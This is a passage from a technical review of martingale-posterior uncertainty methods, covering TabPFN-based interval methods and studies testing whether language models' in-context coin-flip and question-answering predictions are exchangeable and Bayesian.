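| Bayesian model, prior from the data | 14 of 30 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 12.5 |
| Bayesian model, wide prior | 30 of 30 | 1.00 | 1.29 | 0.98 | 33.1 |

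TabPFN's main advantage is that its credible sets are often small for the coverage they achieve, though its coverage is not the most reliable. The weakest results were on simulated yes-or-no outcomes, where coverage ranged from 0.78 to 0.91.

*TabMGP* concludes that the method often outperforms standard Bayesian baselines, but this depends heavily on the choice of baseline. The Bayesian model in its main comparison has a prior centred on the estimate from the same data, with a spread that matches the estimate's uncertainty. This uses the data twice and roughly halves the posterior variance, so poor coverage is to be expected. The model with a wide prior reached the target coverage in every set-up, but *TabMGP* puts it in an appendix because its credible sets are so large.

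The appendix also tests a copula rule that starts from TabPFN's prediction, as Nagler and Rügamer suggest. For linear regression on real data, its coverage ranged from 0.17 to 1.00, compared with 0.90 to 1.00 when TabPFN was used throughout. This isn't quite a fair test of their method, which they designed for predictions at particular feature values rather than coefficients.

Using TabPFN throughout is slow. Each run takes about 70 seconds for categories and 200 seconds for numbers on a graphics processor, so 100 numerical runs would take more than five hours in sequence, though they can run in parallel. A full Markov chain Monte Carlo run for the Bayesian model takes under a minute.

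### Whether the property is necessary

*TabMGP* argues that the martingale and a.c.i.d. conditions are sufficient for a useful posterior but not necessary, and that the current theory may be too strict. It instead checks whether the coefficients settle as a run gets longer, whether the intervals have good coverage, and whether the posterior narrows as real data accumulate. TabPFN mostly passed these checks. Its posterior narrowed around the true coefficients in a simulated regression, and most runs settled within 500 steps. A few runs spiked or diverged, typically when the real rows were too similar.

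A rule can converge without being c.i.d., as the plug-in bell curve does. But good coverage on benchmarks can't establish that a limit exists. Suppose a coin rule follows the urn for 10,000 flips and then alternates between 0.9 and 0.1 forever. Its predictions have no limit, but its coverage matches the urn's exactly in any test that stops within the first 10,000 flips. The benchmark runs in *TabMGP* ended at 1,200 rows or fewer. The version of TabPFN it used accepts only about 10,000 rows, so an infinite run is impossible and the limit is an idealisation.

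I think the benchmarks show only that simulations of this length give useful intervals for tables of this kind, which is enough for many users. For a very different table, there is less reason to trust the result than if the rule had been proven to converge, though even that proof wouldn't guarantee coverage.

The martingale condition ensures that predictions converge and also that they don't shift on average. Like the jump rule, a simulation can converge and still shift the prediction on average. The check for settled runs might not reveal this shift. It measures the average absolute distance between the coefficients from the real table and those from the completed one, and tests whether this distance levels off above zero. If every run moved a coefficient by 0.1 in the same direction and then stopped, the distance would level off at 0.1, even though the runs had no spread.

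A curve can also look flat before the variance has reached its final value. For a rule that behaves like the Bayesian bootstrap, simulating 500 rows after 200 real ones produces 500/700, or 71%, of the final variance. Doubling the simulation to 1,000 rows raises this to 83%, but the standard deviation grows by only 8%, which would be easy to miss on a plot.

### Uncertainty from past revisions

Fortini and colleagues avoid long simulations by measuring how much TabPFN's prediction moved as it received the real data. To find an interval for the probability of "yes" at a chosen x:

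1. Put the real rows in random order.
2. Give TabPFN the first row, then the first two, and so on, recording its prediction gₖ at x each time.
3. Calculate Vₙ, the average of k²(gₖ − gₖ₋₁)².
4. Use gₙ ± 1.96 √(Vₙ/n) as the 95% interval.

For a numerical outcome, the same steps give an interval for the probability that it falls below a chosen value. The formula is the same as for a.c.i.d. rules, but Fortini and colleagues extend it to data with features and prove it under weaker conditions. The a.c.i.d. and quasi-martingale conditions add up the absolute sizes of a prediction's drifts, so they treat steady drift and drift with random signs alike. If a prediction drifts up by 0.0001 at each of 500 steps, it ends 0.05 higher, but if the signs are random, the drifts typically add up to only about 0.002. Fortini and colleagues' *signed conditions* let upward and downward drifts cancel, provided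 the sum of the remaining drifts shrinks fast enough.

They tested the conditions on two small networks trained on coin flips, where they could calculate the drift exactly. The results for both networks were consistent with the signed conditions but violated a stronger quasi-martingale condition. They did not test TabPFN, because the random error that undermined the earlier attempt would have interfered here too. They also had to assume that TabPFN's epistemic variance falls like 1/n.

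A table of 100 rows requires about 100 calls to TabPFN, compared with 50,000 for 100 runs of 500 simulated rows. The computation grows with the cube of the number of rows because each call processes a longer table.

The next table gives coverage for 95% intervals, with the average width in brackets. Each figure comes from 50 simulated datasets with ten features. The second method replaces past revisions with the expected squared size of the next revision, and estimates this by simulating one extra row many times.

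| | Linear, 200 rows | Linear, 1,000 rows | Poisson counts, 200 rows | Poisson counts, 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past revisions | 0.97 (0.39) | 1.00 (0.25) | 0.87 (0.07) | 0.98 (0.10) |
| Next revision | 0.98 (0.47) | 1.00 (0.53) | 0.90 (0.08) | 1.00 (0.25) |
| Bootstrap | 0.93 (0.42) | 0.91 (0.30) | 0.90 (0.13) | 0.85 (0.10) |
| TabPFN, then copula | 0.98 (0.85) | 1.00 (0.55) | 0.30 (0.10) | 0.07 (0.00) |

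The copula method fails on counts, although its update satisfies the martingale condition for continuous outcomes. Past revisions give good coverage with fairly narrow intervals, but the widths don't change with more data as the theory predicts. On the linear data, the width fell from 0.39 to 0.25, while a 1/√n rate would have brought it down to 0.17. On the counts, the intervals got wider with more data. The high coverage at 1,000 rows may therefore come partly from intervals that are too wide, so it is weak evidence for the assumed rate.

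The method can also report low epistemic uncertainty far from the data. It did so in two classification examples, where TabPFN's predictions in those regions came close to an even split between the classes. The formula measures only how far the prediction has moved, so a prediction that stays near 50% because no row has been informative gets the same narrow interval as one that stays there because many rows have confirmed it. Fortini and colleagues suggest that this could help a search for new molecules stay close to known ones, but it is a serious defect for someone who wants a warning about unfamiliar inputs.

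### Bias from small tables

All three methods start from TabPFN's prediction, which can be systematically wrong. Shi and colleagues simulated 100 tables of 300 rows in which the true mean followed a sine curve. At one point on the curve, the true mean was 0.736, but TabPFN's estimates averaged 0.566. A martingale rule can't correct this kind of error because its simulated futures are centred on the current prediction.

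Their method, TabCUQ, produces a *confidence interval*, which should contain the fixed true value in a stated share of repeated datasets. It makes no assumption about how TabPFN's predictions would change with future data:

1. Use TabPFN to estimate the mean at x.
2. Divide the real rows into five groups, and predict each group's outcomes from the other four. Record the errors and subtract their average.
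3. Make a new table with the same features. Each new outcome is the prediction from step 2 plus or minus that row's error, with the sign chosen at random.
4. Estimate the mean at x again from the new table. Repeat steps 3 and 4, usually 100 to 300 times.
5. Let s be the standard deviation of the new estimates and r the largest distance between any of them and the original. The 95% interval is the original estimate ± (1.96s + r).

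For a treatment effect, the method handles treated and untreated people separately and takes the difference between the two estimates each time.

The term r allows for bias. The table below compares coverage with and without it for TabPFN 2.6. The simulated figures are for points near the edges of the data, where bias is usually worst. The ranges cover different set-ups.

| | Without cushion | With cushion |
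|---|---|---|
| Means, one feature | 0.68–0.95 | 0.97–1.00 |
| Means, several features | 0.52–0.85 | 0.93–1.00 |
| Treatment effects | 0.73–0.97 | 0.97–1.00 |
| Seven real datasets, 1,000 rows | 0.61–0.84 | 0.97–1.00 |

For the real datasets, the reference was a model fitted to a much larger sample. The intervals were typically about twice as wide as those from an ideal method given the true bias and variance.

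Bias was a smaller problem for TabPFN 3. In four simulated designs with one feature, coverage without the cushion was 0.85 to 0.94 for TabPFN 3 and 0.74 to 0.91 for version 2.6. With the cushion, TabPFN 3's coverage was at least 0.99. Its intervals were still 2.0 to 2.4 times as wide as the ideal ones.

The cushion is crude. If the new estimates followed a bell curve around the original one, the largest of 100 distances would average about 2.7 standard deviations, so the cushion would make the interval about 2.4 times as wide even with no bias. Its size also depends on the number of repetitions, and increasing them from 100 to 500 enlarged it by 9% to 14%. The proof that the cushion covers the bias applies to kernel regression, a much simpler method than TabPFN, and the cushion can fail where data are sparse. In a simulation where few people at one end of the range received the treatment,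 it raised coverage there from 0.54 to only 0.89.

Intervals may need a cushion even with more data. In a simple linear design with 3,000 rows, intervals without a cushion had only 0.845 coverage, because the standard error had shrunk along with the bias.

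## Testing language models for the property

A company is comparing a new headache drug with ibuprofen and has results from 50 of its 100 patients. To decide whether to stop early, it gives those results to a language model, which generates results for the other 50, one patient at a time. The company repeats this many times and continues the trial only if the drug does well enough on average across these simulated completions.

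*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, a 2024 paper by Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes, uses the example of a randomised trial, in which the order of the patients carries no information. The prediction for patient 100 should therefore be the same, on average, whether the model generates that patient first or after 49 others. If it isn't, the model has changed its prediction because of patients it made up, which Falck and colleagues call an *introspective hallucination*.

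The Martingale Score can't detect this. Falck and colleagues looked for it by having models continue sequences of data and checking whether the continuations looked conditionally identically distributed (c.i.d.).

### Two checks on simulated paths

Heads count as 1 and tails as 0. The first check is the average of the first half of each simulated path minus the average of the second half. For a c.i.d. sequence, these differences average zero over many paths. The jump rule fails this check because its later flips come up heads more often.

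The second check is whether two neighbouring flips are both heads as often as two flips ten places apart. These rates have to match quite precisely, because the probability of two heads determines the epistemic variance. After 25 heads in 50 flips, the urn rule's epistemic variance is only 0.0047, so an error of that size in the probability of two heads could double the variance or reduce it to zero.

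To allow for chance, Falck and colleagues ran the same checks on 300 batches of paths from a conventional Bayesian model and recorded the range that contained 95% of the results. They also discarded paths with extreme averages, so that a few faulty simulations wouldn't determine the outcome. A model can pass both checks without being exchangeable, as the recency-weighted rule would.

### Coins, measurements and patients

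| | Coin flips | Measurements | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | Heads with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 | Bell curve with mean −1, 0 or 1 and variance 1 | Disease in 30% of patients without fever and 70% with it |
| Real observations | 20, 50 or 100 | 20, 50 or 100 | 80 or 100 (the paper gives both) |
| Length of each simulated path | Half or twice the real data | Half or twice the real data | Half the real data |
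| Number of paths | 200 | 200 | 80 |

The models were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in a few settings, GPT-4. Each prompt stated that the observations were independent and came from the same distribution. The prompts for coins also stated that the probability was unknown.

With 50 real flips and simulated paths of 25 flips, most models stayed within the Bayesian range. GPT-4 was the main exception, failing for two of the three coins. Models failed more often with paths of 100 flips. Falck and colleagues also had Llama 2 and Mistral simulate 1,000 flips after 100 real ones, and the simulated flips kept drifting towards heads.

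A perfect Bayesian would fall outside a 95% range about once in twenty checks, so one failure is weak evidence. The results get steadily worse as the paths get longer, which is more convincing.

Measurements were harder to predict, partly because each number takes several tokens. When the true mean was −1 and the models extended 100 real measurements with paths of 50 simulated ones, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. With a mean of 0, short paths often passed. GPT-3.5's success was misleading because its simulated measurements had a variance of 0.71. Any Bayesian who believes the stated noise variance of 1 must predict a variance above 1, since uncertainty about the mean adds to the noise. In the patient experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both fell outside the Bayesian range.

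The models mostly passed on short coin paths, which are of little use for a martingale posterior because they don't yet produce most of the epistemic variance it is meant to measure. For the urn rule with 50 real flips, 25 simulated flips produce only 32% of that variance, and 100 produce 66%.

### How fast uncertainty shrinks

A Bayesian's uncertainty about a coin's bias should shrink like 1/√n, where n is the number of flips seen. To test whether the models' uncertainty does the same, Falck and colleagues gave them more and more flips of a fair coin. Each time, they simulated paths half as long as the data and measured how much the share of heads varied across paths.

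The spread shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had few flips. A strong prior near one half could explain that overconfidence, but not the excess uncertainty after more flips. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate and had also done best on the martingale checks for coins.

A spread that shrinks at the right rate is weaker evidence than one that shrinks at the wrong rate, because ordinary flip noise also shrinks at the right rate. When the simulated paths are half as long as the data, this noise makes up about two thirds of the variance in the simulated shares. A model that always predicted 0.5 would have no epistemic uncertainty, but its spread would still fall like 1/√n. The only difference from a Bayesian model would be that its spread was about 18% narrower.

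### What a failure rules out

If a model's simulated flips are not c.i.d., they are not exchangeable, and no prior over the coin's bias can reproduce them. Falck and colleagues concluded that their tests falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. The tests rule out an exchangeable model of the data for these models and prompts, but they don't identify why the flips are not exchangeable, and some possible causes have little to do with how a model learns from evidence.

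Small errors can accumulate over a long simulation. Suppose a model has a 1% chance at each step of leaving its coin-flipping task, for instance by starting to produce some other kind of text. The chance that this happens at least once is 22% in 25 steps and 63% in 100. A model could therefore be a good Bayesian predictor at nearly every step and still be useless for long simulations. Falck and colleagues concentrated on short paths because errors accumulate in this way.

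Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, may also contribute. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the only instruction-tuned models tested, and they generally did worst. The most informative comparison is between GPT-3.5 and the larger GPT-3, which are otherwise similar. But that is only one pair, and GPT-3.5 did better than the other models in one of the measurement tests.

A model's predictions may also allow for the possibility that the text isn't a record of independent flips. People who invent sequences of heads and tails tend to alternate too much, and training text contains many patterned lists. Suppose a forecaster has seen heads, tails, heads and gives a 20% chance that the list simply alternates and an 80% chance that it records a fair coin. The next item is then heads with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the one after it with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6. Because these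 probabilities differ, the forecaster fails the c.i.d. condition even though it uses Bayes' rule with a prior.

*Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) treats exchangeable models as a special case of a wider Bayesian class in which the next item may depend on recent ones. De Finetti's theorem applies to a transformer only if the transformer is exchangeable.

Falck and colleagues' prompts stated that the flips were independent, so a model that predicted patterns was disregarding or misreading the prompt. That is still a serious fault for the drug company, but it is different from being unable to update on evidence and might have a different remedy. When the researchers trained the smaller GPT-3 further on 10,000 simulated coin sequences, it followed the property more closely but still failed some checks. Networks trained only on exchangeable data, as in the earlier experiments, have not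 learned patterns from internet text that further training would need to undo.

### Coin flips one prediction at a time

Language models have done better in studies that look only at the next flip. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, began with prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model they tested favoured heads. Telling a model without instruction tuning that the coin was biased hardly helped, since it usually gave heads a probability of 60% to 80% whatever the stated bias. Including actual flips in the prompt helped much more. Three flips clearly improved the predictions, though even a hundred didn't bring them all the way to the true bias.

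Another test gave models 50 flips of a coin with a 0.75 chance of heads, followed by 50 flips of one with a 0.25 chance. Ordinary Bayesian updating, which assumes a single coin, ends with a prediction near 0.5. The models' predictions moved further towards 0.25. A rule that discounts old flips matched some models almost perfectly. It keeps counts of heads and tails, multiplies both by γ, a number slightly below 1, before each new flip, and then adds 1 to the matching count. Its prediction is the share of heads in the discounted total.

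Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models update in a broadly Bayesian way and that most of their errors come from poor priors. But this discounted rule is closely related to the recency-weighted rule. Suppose the counts are 8 heads and 4 tails, and γ is 0.9. The predicted probability of heads is 2/3, and it moves to 8.2/11.8 after a head or 7.2/11.8 after a tail. Its expected value is still 2/3, and the same holds for any counts and any γ. The rule is therefore exactly c.i.d. and would pass both of Falck and colleagues' checks.

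In the long run, though, the discounting rule's total count levels off at 1/(1 − γ), so each new flip keeps a weight of 1 − γ. The predictions must then end at 0 or 1, like those of the recency-weighted rule. A model that followed the discounting rule would predict the next flip sensibly, but its martingale posterior would still give zero probability to a fair coin. Such discounting could also explain why uncertainty shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, because old flips would stop adding to the model's confidence. This is only a guess, since Gupta and colleagues don't list either model among those they tested. The switch between coins may also have encouraged the discounting, since it makes sense to discount old flips if the coin may have changed.

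*BayesBench*, a newer benchmark (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), found a different error. It gave seven open models 100 coin flips one at a time in a conversation and compared their predictions with the urn rule's. The models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and had 3 to 70 billion parameters. Smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 0.5. Larger models separated the coins better, but their predictions often moved towards 0 or 1 while the urn rule's remained moderate.

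The form of the question may partly explain this result. Samanta and colleagues asked the models to predict the next flip, then measured the probabilities the models assigned to two answer options. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the best answer is always "heads". A model trained to give good answers might put nearly all its probability on that option even if it does not estimate that the coin is nearly certain to land heads.

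### The price of depending on order

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept the negative results of two 2024 papers on martingale tests, one by Falck and colleagues and the other by Jesson, Beltran-Vélez and Blei. But they argue that these tests measure the wrong thing for anyone who only wants good predictions. If a forecaster's loss is −log p for each outcome, violating exchangeability does not directly increase it. The loss depends only on how far each prediction is from the Bayesian one, which can be measured.

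Suppose the Bayesian prediction is 2/3, and a model predicts 0.60 when the examples come in one order and 0.73 when they come in another. The Bayesian prediction has an unavoidable expected loss of 0.918 bits, and each of the model's predictions adds about 0.014 bits to that. The average of the two predictions, 0.665, adds almost nothing, so nearly all the extra loss comes from relying on a single order. Chlon and colleagues prove that the average extra loss always equals the extra loss of the averaged prediction plus a nonnegative loss from using a single order.

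With 256 examples in the prompt and 1% of a uniform distribution mixed into the predictions, the extra loss on coin flips was 0.020 bits per flip for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.011 for Qwen 2.5 14B. On sequences with four possible symbols, it was 0.039 bits for the 7B model and 0.022 for the 14B model.

The models' predictions were also closer to a Bayesian prediction than to the observed frequencies. The difference was largest with few examples, where observed frequencies give zero probability to anything that hasn't happened yet. With 256 examples, the Bayesian prediction and the observed frequencies are almost the same, so that comparison can't show which one the models match better.

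On 1,200 multiple-choice exam questions, reordering the worked examples changed the 7B model's probability for the correct answer by a standard deviation of 0.016. Averaging over 16 orders reduced the loss slightly but had no clear effect on accuracy.

These results are good evidence that language models predict well one step ahead, but much weaker evidence that their epistemic uncertainty is reliable. The recency-weighted rule can have an even smaller extra loss than the Qwen models and still produce a worthless martingale posterior. If the 14B model's extra loss stayed at 0.011 bits per flip over 100 simulated flips, the general bound on the error in its simulated probabilities would be 0.62, which is too loose to be useful.

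Chlon and colleagues trace the order effects to positional embeddings. Resetting the positions within each example cut the 7B model's sensitivity to order by a factor of about 21 and slightly reduced its accuracy. Small transformers they trained without positional embeddings had no sensitivity to order. Chlon and colleagues call this exact exchangeability, but a model can ignore order without being exchangeable, as the jump rule does.

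### A hundred answers to one question

*From Drift to Coherence*, a 2026 paper by SongEun Kim and colleagues, adapts predictive resampling to question answering, a more common use of language models than continuing a series of coin flips. The model receives a multiple-choice question and a request for a list of 100 answers, which might begin C, A, C, C. Each answer is added to the context before the model gives the next. Because there are only four or five options, the exact probability of each can be read from the model at every step rather than estimated from samples.

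Llama 3.1 8B's average probabilities on questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, shifted noticeably over about the first five answers and then levelled off. The early shift violates the c.i.d. property. The later stability is necessary for the property but doesn't establish it, because the averages can stay steady even if the probabilities change predictably after particular sequences of answers.

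Kim and colleagues reduced the early drift in two ways. The first uses *seed answers*. The model answers the plain question once or five times in separate conversations, and these answers go at the start of the list. The second changes the model's weights with a *self-consistency loss*:

1. Simulate many continuations of the list from the same starting point.
2. Average the model's predictions at an early step, between the first and the fifth, and at a later one, up to the sixth.
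3. Treat the later average as a fixed target, and adjust the weights so that the earlier average moves towards it.

If the loss brings every pair of steps close enough together, the predictions are approximately a martingale. Kim and colleagues prove a bound on the remaining violation that shrinks with the square root of the mismatch. In practice, they trained on only six steps, reasoning that the drift occurs at the start. Both methods reduced drift in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, and combining them worked best.

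The table gives results for Llama on three sets of questions. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its share of correct answers, so lower is better.

| | CommonsenseQA: accuracy | Calibration error | ARC science: accuracy | Calibration error | MMLU exams: accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 78.0% | 0.107 | 80.5% | 0.125 | 61.2% | 0.246 |
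| List of answers | 50.0% | 0.127 | 62.6% | 0.162 | 46.0% | 0.176 |
| List with five seeds | 78.0% | 0.197 | 80.7% | 0.126 | 61.2% | 0.128 |
| Tuned model with five seeds | 77.0% | 0.067 | 80.5% | 0.085 | 62.2% | 0.157 |

Seeds restored the accuracy lost to the list format. Tuning gave the best calibration on two of the three sets. The results were less favourable for OLMo, and with five seeds, tuning raised its calibration error on the MMLU questions from 0.151 to 0.299. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that less drift doesn't always mean better calibration.

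The clearest gain was in Llama's logarithmic penalty, which fell on the MMLU questions from 5.49 for direct answers to 1.07 for the list with five seeds. Direct answers were far too confident, so almost any method that spread the probability out would have helped. The comparison doesn't include simpler methods, such as rescaling the model's probabilities.

### Ignorance or repetition

The accuracy figures make it hard to accept Kim and colleagues' description of the stable prediction as the model's true belief, which it can't reach at the start of the list. Without seeds, the list was right on half of the CommonsenseQA questions, while a single direct answer was right on 78%. If the long list revealed the model's true belief, it should not have been so much less accurate than a direct answer. The seeds probably helped by copying the better direct answers into the context.

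The spread of the final predictions, which is supposed to measure epistemic uncertainty, also depends on how much a model copies its earlier answers. Suppose two models both give answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B a probability of 0.4. The first ignores its earlier answers and keeps these probabilities throughout. The second tends to repeat its earlier answers, following an urn rule that gives its initial probabilities a weight of 2. Both are exactly c.i.d. The epistemic variance is zero for the first model and 0.08 for the second entirely because of this copying, and the two may have exactly the same information about the question.

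The prompt makes this worse because it includes an instruction to draw each answer independently, without conditioning on earlier ones. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would behave like the first model, with no drift and no epistemic variance on any question, even those about which it had no information. The self-consistency loss can't prevent this, because a model whose answers don't depend on its earlier ones also satisfies it.

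A simulated coin flip represents a real flip, which would carry information about the coin, but a model's own answer to a question carries no new information about the correct answer. An ideal reasoner would therefore ignore it. Johnson and colleagues' pair training avoids this problem because it uses real answers. Ordinary language-model training doesn't ensure that a model responds correctly to a list of its own guesses.

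So a settled list may contain some information about ignorance, but this is mixed with a tendency to repeat, and it would take an experiment to separate the two. A useful test would check whether, among questions with the same average confidence, the model is wrong more often on those with a wider spread of final predictions. The published accuracy and calibration figures all use the average prediction, so they don't test the spread. For the tuned model, Kim and colleagues take the next prediction as the answer and skip the long list. This saves computation but gives up the distribution that the martingale posterior was meant to supply.

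In another test of the method, OLMo 3.1 32B wrote a series of solutions to mathematics and science problems. The average of the model's internal representations of the solutions changed more at first and less later. This resembles the multiple-choice result, but similar averages are weak evidence that a whole distribution has settled.

### One imagined example

Jayasekera and colleagues split a model's uncertainty about an answer during in-context learning into aleatoric and epistemic parts, without long simulations. To estimate the aleatoric part, they add one imagined example to the prompt, let the model fill in its outcome, and measure the entropy of the model's new prediction of the answer. If the model is Bayesian, the average of this entropy over the possible outcomes can't be lower than the aleatoric part. They try many imagined examples and keep the lowest average. Subtracting it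 from the total entropy gives a lower bound on the epistemic part.

The bound can be very loose. For the urn rule after seven heads in ten flips, one imagined flip lowers the entropy from 0.918 bits to 0.914 on average. The bound on the epistemic part is therefore 0.004 bits, while the true value is 0.057. A coin flip is the only kind of example to imagine here, but in problems with features, an informative example can be chosen. Small variations on the input in question worked best.

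Jayasekera and colleagues use the martingale property as a filter. They average predictions over several orders of the real examples, then reject any imagined example that shifts the average prediction by more than a set amount. This removes the most obvious violations, but they point out that it doesn't make the model Bayesian.

On simple simulated tasks with Qwen 2.5 14B, epistemic variance fell as the number of examples grew and was higher for inputs farther from them, as it should be. A harder test used a five-armed bandit, where the player adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's estimated reward. Basing the bonus on epistemic variance instead of total variance reduced regret in the worst runs at every setting. For example, with a base reward level of 0.6 and a moderate bonus, regret in those runs fell from 0.198 to 0.149. A standard algorithm with no language model still did better,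 with a regret of 0.127.

The method was less reliable at recognising questions from an unfamiliar dataset. Epistemic uncertainty did better than total uncertainty in four of six pairings, but it did worse than random guessing in three of the six.

Jayasekera and colleagues also tried a martingale posterior, fitting conventional statistical models to the real data together with data generated by the language model. The split between the two kinds of uncertainty depended heavily on which model they fitted, and the total uncertainty differed from the entropy of the language model's own prediction. The totals would match if the simulations were c.i.d. and the fitted model were suitable, so at least one of those conditions failed.

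### Newer models

No published study appears to test the c.i.d. property on the frontier models of 2026. The newest models in the studies above are from the OLMo 3 family, and Samanta and colleagues used models from 2024 in a benchmark dated July 2026. GPT-4's successors may not share its failures on short coin paths or the better results of smaller models without instruction tuning.

Commercial chat models are hard to test because chat interfaces usually label who wrote what. The model must not be able to tell the real data from its own additions, since it might reasonably treat them differently. Falck and colleagues got around this with GPT-4 by requesting one flip at a time and moving each flip into the user's part of the prompt. With this method, 200 paths of 100 flips take 20,000 requests, for a single coin and a single amount of real data. Models that reason at length before answering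 are also hard to test, because the probability of an answer depends on the reasoning that precedes it, and a tester has to estimate that probability from many separate runs.
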